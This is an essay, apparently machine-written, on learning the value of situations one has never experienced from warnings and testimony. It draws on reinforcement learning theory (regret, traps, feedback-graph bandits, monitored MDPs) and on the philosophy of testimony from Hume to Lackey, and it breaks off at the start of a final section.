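# Learning from warnings and testimony about situations one has never been in

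## Why some values cannot be learned by trying

Learning from warnings and testimony means judging how good or bad a situation is from what others communicate about it, without entering it. People form most of their beliefs about poisons, live wires and distant wars this way. Philosophers study when such beliefs are justified, and psychologists study how people use them. Engineers face the same problem when they design a machine that has to avoid damage it has never suffered. *Social Epistemology*, an open textbook chapter from Rebus Community, gives poisonous mushrooms as an example of what true beliefs protect us from, and adds that nobody can get all the true beliefs they need alone.

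For example, a forager finds a white mushroom with a ring around the stem and does not recognise it. A companion has told her that it is poisonous. She has never eaten one or watched anyone else do so. She wants to know how good or bad eating it would be, but the obvious method, taking a bite, may be the one she cannot use.

### The forager's problem as a learning problem

Much of the vocabulary for her situation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can work out what to do from numerical feedback. A state is a situation the agent can be in, described in enough detail to determine what can happen next. Standing hungry in the wood with the mushroom in hand is one state, and having eaten it is another. Reward is how good a state is in itself. The *Introduction* to Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* describes a state's value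 as roughly the total reward an agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. If the mushroom tastes delicious but destroys the liver over the following week, the first mouthful has a high reward and a very low value. According to the textbook, values are also much harder to find out than rewards, because the environment provides rewards more or less directly, whereas the agent has to estimate values from long runs of observations.

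A policy is a rule for choosing what the agent does in each state, given what it has seen so far. For example, "Eat only what I have eaten before" is a fairly safe policy. Exploration means choosing an action the agent hasn't tried, or hasn't tried enough, for the information it may reveal.

To compare policies one needs a measure of how badly they do. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, use regret, which is how much less reward an agent collects than the best policy would have collected in the same world. If G(π) stands for the total reward that policy π can expect to collect by some date, then

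regret(π) = max G(π′) − G(π),

where the maximum runs over every possible policy π′. Suppose the forager has 10,000 meals ahead of her, each worth 1. If the mushroom is deadly, eating it now costs her nearly 10,000 in regret. If it is harmless, worth 2, and turns up at one meal in a hundred, a lifetime of refusing it costs her 100. The second error is far smaller, but it is still an error, and a policy of heeding every warning is not free.

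### How trial and error works

An agent that learns by trial and error takes an action, receives a reward, and moves its estimate of that action towards the reward. It then favours the actions with higher estimates but sometimes tries others. Where chance affects the outcome, it has to try each action many times before the average settles. Mistakes lose the agent some reward, but trial and error tends to correct overestimates, because an agent that overrates a berry keeps eating it and learns that it is worse than expected. Trial and error corrects underestimates less well. Denrell discusses this asymmetry in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* as the hot stove effect, in which a learner who avoids whatever looks bad stops collecting the evidence that would show it to be good. A false warning can have the same effect, since a forager who believes that a mushroom is poisonous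 never eats it and never learns otherwise. More exploration would correct these errors if the agent survived it, got accurate feedback, and met the harm often enough to notice, but a forager cannot count on any of these conditions.

### Traps

A trap is a state that the agent cannot leave, or whose damage it cannot undo. If the mushroom is deadly, the forager's first observation of its effects is also her last, so she cannot use it in any later decision. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) point out that the same holds for artificial agents. Death ought to count as a very large negative reward, but it gives the agent no feedback. They ran a standard trial-and-error algorithm in a simulated environment called Sidewalk, where entering certain places ends the run without any signal that something bad has happened. The algorithm never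 reached the goal. They attribute this mainly to the missing signal, but acknowledge that the algorithm also explores poorly, so the result does not isolate the effect of traps.

Theorists often assume that there are no traps. For some of their results, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay where it is. They say that they make this assumption for theoretical convenience and that such conditions typically fail outside toy problems.

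An agent with a model of its environment can consider a situation before experiencing it, but it can plan to avoid a trap only if the model represents the trap as bad. A model built only from the agent's own past won't contain that information. It has to come from something else, such as an inborn aversion, a resemblance to milder things the agent has survived, or what someone else has told it.

### States that distort the judge

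Everitt and colleagues describe a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. They distinguish the true reward of a state from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. In the shower, the observed reward is 1, the maximum, whatever the true reward is.

This differs from ordinary noise. With a noisy sensor the errors average out, and a robot that visits often enough will arrive at the right answer. In the shower every visit returns the same false reading, and a robot that takes its readings at face value grows more confident each time. The dead forager learns nothing, whereas this robot goes on learning and gets steadily further from the truth. Nor can it settle the matter by looking harder from inside the shower, since the instrument it would use for looking is the broken one. (How much a designer must assume before such a robot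 can learn anything reliable is the subject of a theory of corrupt rewards.)

An addictive drug may do something similar by a different route. Suppose that taking it makes a person crave it and think well of it. She may describe her pleasure accurately, but she no longer judges the drug by the standard she had when deciding whether to take it. Whether a changed standard is always worse is debatable. But if the change is part of the harm, we would expect her to approve of the drug whether or not it was good for her, so her earlier self could learn very little from that approval.

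### Harms too rare to meet

The forager could also survive the mushroom, think clearly about it, and still misjudge it. Suppose each meal independently carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm. The probability that 50 meals pass without harm is 0.999^50, or about 95%. She would need to eat about 3,000 meals to have a 95% chance of being seriously harmed at least once.

If a good meal is worth 1 and the harm −10,000, the average reward per meal is about −9, so the mushroom is not worth eating. Yet about nineteen in twenty foragers who try it fifty times will come to no harm and will estimate the average at +1. A forager who is harmed once in her fifty meals will estimate it at about −200, which is far too low. These errors cancel out across a great many foragers, but each forager has only her own record to go by.

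People behave as this arithmetic suggests. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between two gambles. Half of the students read the outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unmarked buttons. Each click showed one sampled outcome, and these students could click as often as they wished before choosing which button to play for money. They stopped early, after a median of 15 clicks per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability.

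In one problem, which resembles the mushroom example, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average. Among students who read a description of the options, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had sampled the options themselves. Each point was worth only a couple of cents, so the experiment is weak evidence about how long people would keep sampling if their health depended on it. It also doesn't prove that descriptions give people an accurate picture. Hertwig and colleagues interpreted the results as showing that people who decide from descriptions give rare events too much weight.

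A group may find out what one forager cannot. If a hundred foragers each eat the mushroom fifty times, the chance that nobody comes to harm in those 5,000 meals is below 1%. But each forager has only her own fifty meals to learn from, so she benefits from the others' experience only if they tell her about it.

### What passes from one person to another

The textbook's *Introduction* argues that an agent must be able to learn from its own experience in uncharted territory, where learning should be most beneficial, because a supervisor can rarely supply examples that are both correct and representative. This is surely right for a mushroom that nobody has ever eaten, but the forager is new to a wood that other people already know.

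Her companion has given her testimony, a notion that philosophers have found hard to define. Some equate it with assertion. Coady also requires that the statement be evidence and that the speaker offer it as evidence, have the competence or credentials to state it truly, and direct it to people who need evidence on an unresolved question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* records an objection to the first of these conditions. A speaker whom everyone knows to be hopeless on some subject still seems to testify when he talks about it, although his word is no evidence. Graham's alternative still requires the speaker to offer the statement as evidence, but doesn't require it to be evidence. A similar definition suits the forager best, on which testimony is someone's saying that something is so, offered to a hearer as a reason to believe it. This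 definition doesn't presuppose that the companion knows anything about mushrooms, and the forager has yet to find out whether the companion does.

A warning communicates that something would be bad for the hearer, usually to get the hearer to prevent it. It therefore both describes a situation and directs action. Searle illustrates the difference in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down everything he puts in his cart. The two lists end up identical, but the detective's is supposed to match what the man does, while the man is supposed to do what his own list says. "It is poisonous" works like the detective's list and "don't eat it" like the shopper's. How far a warning describes or directs depends on its form. According to *Threats, Warnings, and Assertions*, unconditional warnings mainly assert something, while conditional ones ("if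 you eat that, you'll be ill") are best explained as several speech acts combined. A warning may also direct action successfully through a false description, as when a parent exaggerates a danger to keep a child away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that I have not warned someone unless he heard what I said.

The companion could have passed on what he knows in other ways, and his choice affects what the forager has to work out for herself. He might report an outcome: "My brother ate one of these and was dead by Sunday." She would then have to decide whether the mushroom caused the death and whether hers is the same kind. Such reports have some of the same problems as first-hand trying, since people who died can't report what happened and people who praise a drug may be under its influence. With a warning, he passes on a conclusion,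 mostly without the cases behind it. A warning is quick to give and follow, but she cannot tell from "it is poisonous" whether one person felt sick or forty died.

A demonstration shows what a person does, but the learner has to infer why. If a forager steps over a white mushroom and picks the brown ones beside it, someone watching may infer that the white one is dangerous, or only that the forager dislikes the taste. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person act and infers what the person finds rewarding, is open to the same kind of misreading. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, the machine takes a supervisor's action to mean that he would like to stay where he is, and so greatly overestimates how good that place is.

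An agent can also be shown what not to do. In Sidewalk, Sanchez and colleagues prepared 38 short sequences of steps approaching the fatal place and 38 harmless ones, then penalised their agent whenever its movements resembled the first set. When a loose or moderate resemblance was enough to trigger the penalty, the agent lasted 129 and 135 steps on average, out of a possible 150, compared with 115 for an agent trained without the penalty. These averages come from only five runs, and the reward for reaching the goal stayed at practically zero in every version, so the agent had learned some caution but very little about where to go.

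Lastly, the forager can describe the mushroom to an elder back at camp and ask how bad it would be to eat it. The elder can then evaluate a situation that neither of them is in. The forager chooses the question, which she cannot do when she overhears a story or watches someone at work. But the elder is judging her description, so if she forgets to mention the ring around the stem, the answer may apply to a different mushroom.

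Before acting on any of this, she has to decide which situations are informative about the one in question, whether to believe what she hears, how far to move her estimate, whether another person's verdict would hold for her, and what to do when it conflicts with her own experience. Anyone who builds a learning machine has to write rules for the same judgements, and theorems and experiments on these machines show where those rules hold and fail.

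## Which situations carry information about which others

The forager can start by listing what she could learn in each situation. Eating a brown mushroom shows her how good brown mushrooms are. Visiting the elder may show her how good both the brown and the white ones are, although it takes an afternoon she could have spent gathering. She can draw this list as an observation graph, a diagram with an arrow from state A to state B whenever being in A can reveal the reward of B. An arrow from a state back to itself means that an agent in that state can see how good that state is.

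At one extreme, each state is self-observing and its only arrow runs to itself, so the agent can learn a state's reward only by being in it. The forager would be in this position if she were alone in a wood where no two kinds of mushroom had anything in common. At the other extreme, arrows run from every state to every state. Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, give the example of an investor who puts all his money into one stock each day and sees at the close how every stock has done, so he can learn that a stock is bad without owning it.

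If the white mushroom is deadly, the forager can't use what she would learn by eating it. She needs to learn about it from a situation she can survive, such as asking someone who knows.

### Seeing a reward and inferring it

*Bandits on Graphs and Structures* (Valko, 2016) distinguishes two ways one choice can inform an agent about another. The agent may see the other choice's reward directly, as the investor does, or it may see only the reward of its own choice and have to infer the other from similarity. For example, a system that recommends films can't ask a user to rate every film first, so it assumes that she will like similar films about equally. Valko describes methods whose regret depends on roughly how many broad patterns are needed to describe the ratings, rather than on the number of films.

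Suppose that the rewards of two mushrooms follow a normal distribution, and that the forager gives each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 because they look alike. She tastes one and its reward is −2. Her expectation for the other falls to 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6, and its variance falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Her probability that the second mushroom is better than 0 drops from 50% to about 0.4%. Tasting the first mushroom again won't reduce the variance below 0.36, because the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the two.

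All of this depends on the 0.8. If the two rewards are in fact unrelated, the tasting was no evidence about the second mushroom, and its chance of being better than 0 is still 50%. The forager will avoid it anyway and so won't discover her mistake. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the first mushroom is delicious, with a reward of +2, she will expect +1.6 from its poisonous double and think it almost certainly safe. Eating more of the delicious one won't correct her, since only an observation of the double itself can do that. (A learner takes the same risk when it uses advice about one state in a similar one.)

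### Regret when the information is elsewhere

*From Bandits to Experts* (Mannor and Shamir, 2011) bases a theory of learning on these graphs. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses one of K actions and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also sees the reward of every action that an arrow connects to from the chosen one. Each action is in effect a state that the learner enters for one round. The rewards can vary in any way from round to round, and an adversary may even have picked them. Regret here is the difference between the total reward of the best single action in hindsight and the learner's total reward. This is a less demanding comparison than one with the best possible policy.

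If each action reveals only its own reward, the learner faces a multi-armed bandit problem, and the lowest regret it can guarantee is of order √(KT), meaning that constant factors are ignored. If every action reveals all the rewards, the regret falls to order √(T log K). Mannor and Shamir showed that for graphs between these extremes whose arrows all run both ways, the regret is of order √(αT), apart from logarithmic factors. The independence number α is the size of the largest set of actions with no arrows between them. For five mushrooms that reveal only themselves, α is 5, and it drops to 4 if two of them reveal each other.

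According to Mannor and Shamir, an arrow counts if it gives the learner an estimate that is right on average and stays within known limits, even if the estimate isn't exact. In their example, someone who clicks on an advertisement for a holiday in Hawaii would probably have clicked on one for a similar holiday there. A click can also be evidence against another advertisement, since someone who clicks on an advertisement for running shoes probably wouldn't have clicked on one for wheelchair accessories.

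Related options often come in families. *On Interpolating Experts and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, He and Zhang, 2023) derives the regret when choosing any member of a family reveals the rewards of all its members. The regret is of order √(T Σ log(mₖ + 1)), where mₖ is the size of family k. By this formula, ignoring constants, sorting 100 mushrooms into four such families of 25 cuts the regret by more than half.

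Mannor and Shamir assumed that the learner always sees the reward of its own choice. Alon and colleagues dropped this assumption. One of their examples is a police officer who stands in one of several places each day and gets a nightly report of the crimes committed. He learns what happened everywhere except where he stood, since he can't tell whether he prevented a crime there or nobody had planned one. In another example, one action reveals everything but always has the worst possible outcome, and the others reveal nothing.

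Alon and colleagues classified each action by the arrows that lead to it, and each graph by its least observable action. The last column below gives the regret over a million rounds when α and δ are both 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Class | Arrows leading to the action | Order of regret | A million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly observable | One from itself, or one from every other action, or both | √(αT) | 1,000 |
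| Weakly observable | At least one, but neither of the above | δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Unobservable | None | T | 1,000,000 |

The weak domination number δ is the smallest number of actions that together reveal all the weakly observable ones. If one elder knows every mushroom, δ is 1, and if three elders each know a different family, δ is 3. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Bandits with Graph Feedback*, improved the guarantee for weakly observable graphs with a variant of δ that is never larger and sometimes smaller by a factor of order log K.

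The officer's problem is strongly observable, so his regret is of the same order as if he could see every outcome. A learner can therefore learn quickly even when taking an action doesn't reveal that action's outcome, as long as taking any other action does. If an action is unobservable, the learner can never find out whether its reward is the best or the worst in every round.

The weakly observable case is closest to the forager's. Suppose the white mushroom harms her so slowly that she never connects the harm to the mushroom, and only the elder can tell her about it. Learning is slower in this case. Suppose one action is better than its rivals by a small amount d per round, and the learner can compare them only by taking an action that loses 1 each time. Distinguishing a difference of d from chance takes about 1/d² observations, so the learner loses about 1/d² if it finds the best action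 and about dT over T rounds if it never does. The hardest case is when these losses are equal, at d = T^(−1/3), and the learner then loses about T^(2/3) whatever it does. Over a million rounds, the hardest difference is 0.01, and the learner loses about 10,000 either by spending 10,000 rounds comparing actions or by losing 0.01 in every round.

Investigating self-observing actions causes less loss, because each choice of a slightly inferior action loses only d. The 1/d² observations then lose about 1/d in total. This equals dT when d = 1/√T, so the loss is about √T. The forager learns slowly because each visit to the elder causes the same loss, however small the difference she is trying to detect. If a visit caused a loss of 0.001 instead of 1, the same calculation would give a tenth of the regret.

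Alon and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves these rates. It usually favours the actions that have done well so far, but in a small share of rounds it picks at random from a set of informative actions. With ten actions, one of which reveals everything, and a million rounds, it would do this about 1.3% of the time. To correct for seeing some losses more often than others, it divides each loss it sees by the probability of seeing it. If it has a 20% chance of seeing a loss of 0.6, it counts that loss as 3 when it sees it and 0 otherwise, which averages out at 0.6.

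The forager can rely on these guarantees only with some care, because they assume that the loss in any round is at most 1 and that every round offers the same choices. The theory therefore doesn't cover traps. The learner must also know the graph. Alon and colleagues showed that if the graph changes from round to round and the learner sees it only after choosing, regret in weakly observable problems can rise to order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), even when a single action would have revealed everything. A forager who knows that one of the K people in camp is an expert today, but not which one, is in roughly this position. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (2016) deals with learners who never see the whole graph.

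### What results of 2026 add

Mannor and Shamir required estimates that are right on average, but an inference from similarity may be consistently off. Castiglioni, Lunghi and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the $T^{3/4}$ Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs*, encountered this problem while studying a broker who posts one price to a seller and another to a buyer, and sees only whether they trade. The broker can estimate how the profits of different price pairs are related, but only to within some error ε. For graphs whose arrows carry estimates with this error, they give an algorithm whose regret is of order √(αT) + εT, again apart from logarithms. The second term grows in proportion to time, so it eventually dominates however small ε is.

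For example, with 100 actions, α = 4 and ε = 0.05, the guarantee over 10,000 rounds is about 200 + 500 = 700 for a learner that uses the resemblances, and about 1,000 for one that ignores them and learns about each action separately. Over a million rounds, the figures are 52,000 and 10,000. Ignoring the resemblances gives the better guarantee after about 25,600 rounds. A rough resemblance is therefore most useful to someone who has little time to learn, or who can't safely observe the thing itself and has no better source of information.

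Switching between options may also take time or effort, as when a forager has to walk between two patches to compare them. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*, analysed the case in which each change of action adds 1 to the learner's loss. Regret stays at order √T, apart from logarithms, only if every pair of actions includes one that reveals both. Otherwise it is of order T if some action is unobservable, and of order γ^(1/3) T^(2/3) if not, where γ is the smallest number of actions that together reveal everything.

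Having one action that reveals all the others is neither necessary nor sufficient for fast learning. If three actions form a ring in which each reveals itself and the next, no action reveals everything, but the learner can compare any two while staying at one of them, and its regret is of order √T. If instead two actions reveal only themselves and a third reveals all three, the learner can compare the first two only by repeatedly switching between them or by using the third, which may be a bad action. Its regret then rises to order T^(2/3).

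The rates so far are for the worst case. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs*, show that regret can be much lower when some action loses very little. For strongly observable graphs they achieve regret of order √(αL*) + α, where L* is the best action's total loss over T rounds. If α is 4 and the best action loses only 100 in a million rounds, this comes to about 24 instead of 2,000. They note that earlier work ruled out guarantees of this form for weakly observable graphs. A learner that has to take other actions to get its information may therefore incur extra losses, however good the best action is.

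### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

In a feedback graph, the same action always reveals the same things. In practice, what an agent can see often depends on its earlier actions, such as whether it switched on a sensor, or on its circumstances, such as whether its supervisor has gone home. Monitored Markov decision processes describe such problems. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and rules for how states change, and what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. Each time the agent acts, the environment produces a reward, and the monitor either passes it on to the agent or returns a blank. The agent's goal is to maximise the sum of both kinds of reward, including rewards it never sees, such as one for watering the plants while its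 owners are away.

The theory usually assumes that the monitor is truthful, meaning it may hide a reward but can't misreport one. That assumption fails for the robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower, so its case needs a different theory.

Hidden rewards can make a common method of exploration fail, in which the agent assumes that anything untried is excellent and tries it. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent at one end and a large coin at the other. The agent can't see what a coin is worth unless it has first taken a penalty for pushing a button. An optimistic agent has no reason to take the penalty, so it collects the nearer coin without seeing its value, stays as optimistic as before and collects the same coin again. Trial and error normally corrects overestimates, but here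 the agent never sees the disappointing reward. Parisi and colleagues' algorithm instead goes at intervals to whichever state and action it has tried least, whether or not that looks worthwhile. They prove that it eventually finds an optimal policy, provided that every reward becomes visible under some conditions the agent can keep returning to.

When some rewards never become visible, the agent can't distinguish between worlds that differ only in those rewards. The problem is solvable if one policy is best in all of these worlds. Otherwise it is unsolvable, and the agent can never know whether it is behaving well. For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, adopt a pessimistic rule. The agent assumes that every reward it can never observe has the lowest possible value, and then does as well as it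 can under that assumption. In their illustration, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. If the agent can never see what lies at the end of the third path, it takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

The rule avoids the worst outcome, but it also makes the agent miss every hidden treasure. The agent must also know how bad a reward can be, and if that limit is very low, it will make great efforts to avoid places that may be harmless. A reliable report from someone who has been down the third path would remove the difficulty by ruling out some of the worlds the agent can't otherwise tell apart.

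An agent that is pessimistic from the beginning never looks for rewards that are hard but not impossible to see. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In some, the agent pursues reward and is optimistic about rewards it has seen only a few times but pessimistic about those it has never seen. In others, it tries to observe rewards it hasn't yet seen, and gives less weight to attempts that keep failing. If n attempts have revealed nothing, it treats the chance that another will succeed as at most 1 − e^(−b/n), where a larger b makes it slower to give up. With b = 3, this limit is 26% after ten failures and 3% after a hundred.

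The paper proves that, with high probability, the algorithm behaves almost as well as the pessimistic rule allows in all but a limited number of steps. That limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so if the monitor works half as often, the guarantee allows twice as many bad steps. For a simpler problem, the paper shows that no algorithm can essentially improve on this dependence on ρ.

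Their main test is a small grid with a treasure worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and some squares whose reward the agent can never see. A button turns on the monitor, which subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward at each step. The new algorithm learned to reach the treasure and avoid both the snake and the hidden squares, even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time it was on. When the agent knew in advance how that monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps on average. Parisi and colleagues' earlier algorithm kept visiting the hidden squares. The new algorithm did better than the earlier one on 43 of 48 benchmark problems and about equally well on the other five.

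The grid comparison somewhat favours the new method. The earlier algorithm starts from random guesses about rewards and never revises its guesses about the hidden squares. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that it would also eventually learn the right behaviour if it started from pessimistic guesses. The hidden squares were also worth −10, which is what a pessimistic agent would assume, so the experiment doesn't measure how much reward such an agent would miss when hidden squares are good.

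The algorithm counts visits to each state, which is impossible in large problems. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) instead uses a neural network to predict unseen rewards from rewards the agent has seen in similar situations. In its simulation, a robot waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid, which is enough to produce more than 10^18 states. The robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant. It loses 1 for watering a wet plant, 0.2 for spilling water on the floor, and 0.2 for each step of monitoring it requests. The robot with the reward predictor soon learned to water properly and stopped asking for monitoring. A robot that treated unseen rewards as zero kept asking all the time, and one that ignored unseen rewards asked whenever it watered.

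By using similarity, the agents came close to the best policy even in some problems that count as unsolvable when an agent has to learn about each state separately. But Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that agents sometimes behaved badly because they extended what they had learned to situations where it didn't apply. Their remedy is to train many reward predictors, draw N of them and choose a policy by its average result under the k that rate it worst. Suppose five predictors give an unfamiliar action rewards of 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1. The average of all five is 0.2, which makes the action look worth trying, but the average of the worst two is −1. Using the worst two therefore makes the agent cautious where predictions differ. It doesn't make the agent cautious about a white mushroom if every predictor has learned that white mushrooms are like brown ones, because the predictions will then agree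 and the agent will eat it.

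## Whether a report or a warning is a reason to believe

The forager can learn about the white mushroom by asking her companion only if she has reason to believe his answer. He may be lying or mistaken. Few philosophers doubt that people learn from one another, and according to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), much of the debate is about how and when they do. Reductionists hold that the forager needs independent grounds for trusting her companion, and they reduce learning from testimony to perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists hold that she may believe him unless something counts against doing so.

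### Hume's argument from experience

David Hume made the classic case for reductionism in "Of Miracles" (1748). He argues that we can learn which events go together only from experience, not by thought alone. This includes the connection between someone saying a thing and its being true, so our confidence in testimony must come from having found that reports usually match the facts. On his view, we have reason to trust people only because we have observed that they mostly have decent memories, lean towards the truth and feel shame when caught in a lie. The first part of the essay is reprinted after LOUIS's *Biography of David Hume* in a reader from Louisiana's library network.

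So trust should vary with the circumstances. Hume is suspicious of witnesses who contradict each other, who have a stake in what they say, or who hesitate or insist too strongly. If the companion wants the mushroom for his own supper, the forager has less reason to believe his warning.

An unlikely story also deserves less belief than a likely one from the same witness, because we have to weigh our experience of witnesses against our experience of the world. Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. The prince was wrong, but Hume thinks he reasoned justly, since nothing in his life had resembled freezing. This is a problem for learning from warnings, because the forager most needs her companion's word when a danger is unlike anything she has met, which is when Hume would have her discount it. Hume does allow that very strong testimony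 could have persuaded the prince, because frost was only unlike his experience and didn't contradict it. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume’s ‘Of Miracles’*, notes that philosophers still disagree about what the argument means and whether it works.

Coady objects to the evidence Hume relies on. Hume appeals to "our" observation that testimony is reliable, which could mean the hearer's own observation or everyone's. The forager has personally checked very few of the things people have told her about medicine, history or distant places, so her own record is too thin to support trust in testimony generally. Humanity's record is much larger, but she knows of it only because others have told her. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the problem, if she checks Alice's word against Bill's and Bill's against Carly's, she must either return to Alice or keep checking new people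 without end. Hume's argument therefore seems to leave us with almost no right to believe what people tell us, although he thought such beliefs indispensable.

### Fricker's local version

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that nobody can establish the reliability of testimony as a whole without relying on testimony. But she denies that a hearer has to. She reconstructs the anti-reductionist's reasoning as follows:

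1. People often gain knowledge from testimony.
2. A hearer can't generally confirm, independently, that a given speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people can gain knowledge from testimony only if they have a right to trust speakers without confirmation.
4. So they have that right.

Fricker rejects the second step. The forager needs reason to trust this companion about this mushroom, and she can often get that without taking his word for it. She doesn't need to know that most people tell the truth about most things.

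Fricker defines a speaker as trustworthy about a particular statement if the statement is sincere and the speaker is competent. He is competent if the statement would be true if he sincerely asserted it on that occasion. She words this condition so that it concerns the speaker. If competence about whether a mushroom is poisonous required only that either he doesn't call it poisonous or it is poisonous, any poisonous mushroom would satisfy the condition, even if he were guessing. A forager who already knew that the mushroom was poisonous could then "confirm" the speaker's trustworthiness without knowing anything about him.

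Fricker asks fairly little of hearers. A hearer should be alert enough to notice any signs that the speaker is lying or doesn't know what he is talking about. Much of this monitoring is unconscious, so she may be able to say only that she didn't like the look of him. If there are no such signs, she may assume he is sincere. She may also assume he is competent, but only on matters that nearly everyone gets right, such as his own name, what he had for breakfast or a familiar object in front of him. On anything else, she has to know something about his abilities and how he is placed to know.

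If a stranger shouts that there is a snake on the path, a forager may believe him, because people can usually recognise a snake in front of them. But if he tells her that white mushrooms destroy the liver, she may not believe him until she has some idea how he would know.

A good record helps, but Fricker thinks the hearer does better to work out why the speaker made the claim. Someone who is wrong about most things can still be right about having a headache, and a reliable person may be wrong about a subject they are emotionally involved in. When someone reliable claims to have seen flying saucers, we wonder whether she has gone mad, is joking, has been tricked, or is right. Whether we trust her depends on which of these best explains her claim.

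One objection to this view concerns a traveller who asks a stranger in an unfamiliar town the way to her hotel. It seems reasonable for her to believe his answer, although she knows almost nothing about him or about how honest people in the town are. Kenyon replies for the reductionist that the traveller can use the context. For instance, she may have seen that he walks like someone who knows the streets, and he has nothing obvious to gain by misleading her. This is plausible for directions but less so for advice about wild mushrooms, because looking at home in a wood is poor evidence that someone knows which ones are poisonous.

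Young children are a harder case. A three-year-old hasn't lived long enough to check whether her parents are reliable, yet she seems to learn from them that the stove is hot. Fricker suggests that children at some stage trust speakers without being able to conceive that a speaker might be wrong. She thinks that knowledge requires being able to defend a belief, so on her view such a child doesn't know that the stove is hot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fricker later allowed children to believe what they are told without positive reasons, but still required such reasons of adults. This correctly allows the child to learn about the stove, but it applies two standards to what looks like one way of learning.

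Some philosophers also argue from experiments in social psychology that people are bad at spotting false testimony, which would mean that monitoring protects hearers much less than Fricker supposes. Others dispute this reading of the experiments. Even if it is right, it casts more doubt on judgements of sincerity than on judgements of competence. The forager's companion is more likely to be mistaken about mushrooms than to be lying about them, and she can ask him where he learned about them even if she can't tell from his face whether he is lying.

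### A default right to believe

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought that nature equips people to learn from one another before they can reason about it. He described two matching dispositions, one to say what we believe (the principle of veracity) and one to believe what others tell us (the principle of credulity). In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) he argued that this trust does not come from experience. If it did, it would be weakest in infancy and grow as experience accumulated, but children believe nearly everything they are told until experience teaches them to hold back. Reid also argued that whatever entitles us to rely on our senses without first proving them reliable entitles us to rely on testimony too.

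A reductionist can accept all of this as an account of how people come to trust. It doesn't follow that the trust is justified, since a natural disposition to believe could still produce false beliefs. The parallel with the senses is also imperfect, because speakers, unlike the senses, can have a motive to deceive.

Tyler Burge tried to derive the right to believe what we are told from reason rather than from nature. In *Content Preservation* (1993) he argued that when a hearer understands a message as presenting something as true, she may presume that it comes from a rational source. In his view, reason has the function of presenting truths, so a rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truth. She may therefore accept the message unless she has stronger reasons not to. But lying can be rational. Burge answered that a liar turns reason against its function, so lying departs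 from the normal case and the hearer needs some sign of it before she loses her entitlement. This shows at most that lying is a misuse of reason, and a misuse can be common. Fricker points out that honest mistakes are common too, and that where a fair share of statements on a subject are false, we shouldn't infer that one is true merely because someone has made it.

Critics argue that the default view makes us gullible, citing an example from Jennifer Lackey. In it, you see aliens drop a notebook that seems to be written in English and says that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no evidence against the story, but you don't know whether these creatures tell the truth, write fiction, or use the words as we do. The default view still permits you to believe the story, which seems wrong.

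Some anti-reductionists reply that a hearer must stay alert for reasons to doubt. This deals with the careless reader but hardly with the notebook, where there is nothing more to notice. As Fricker observes, it also concedes much of the original position, because a duty to keep looking for signs of untrustworthiness is nearly the same as a duty to assess the speaker. The two sides then agree about most conversations but still disagree about a hearer who has looked and found no evidence either way, such as a forager who finds a note pinned to a tree that reads "White mushrooms here are deadly".

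On Lackey's own proposal, the hearer needs only enough positive reasons to make relying on the speaker not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. The traveller in the unknown town then needs far less than a full case for trusting the stranger, provided the stranger does know the way. This seems the most reasonable of the positions for the forager, although she may be unable to tell a reliable speaker from a lucky guesser, so she can meet her requirement without knowing whether the speaker has met his.

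### Passing on what one doesn't know

Lackey gives two cases against the transmission view, the view that a hearer can come to know something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it.

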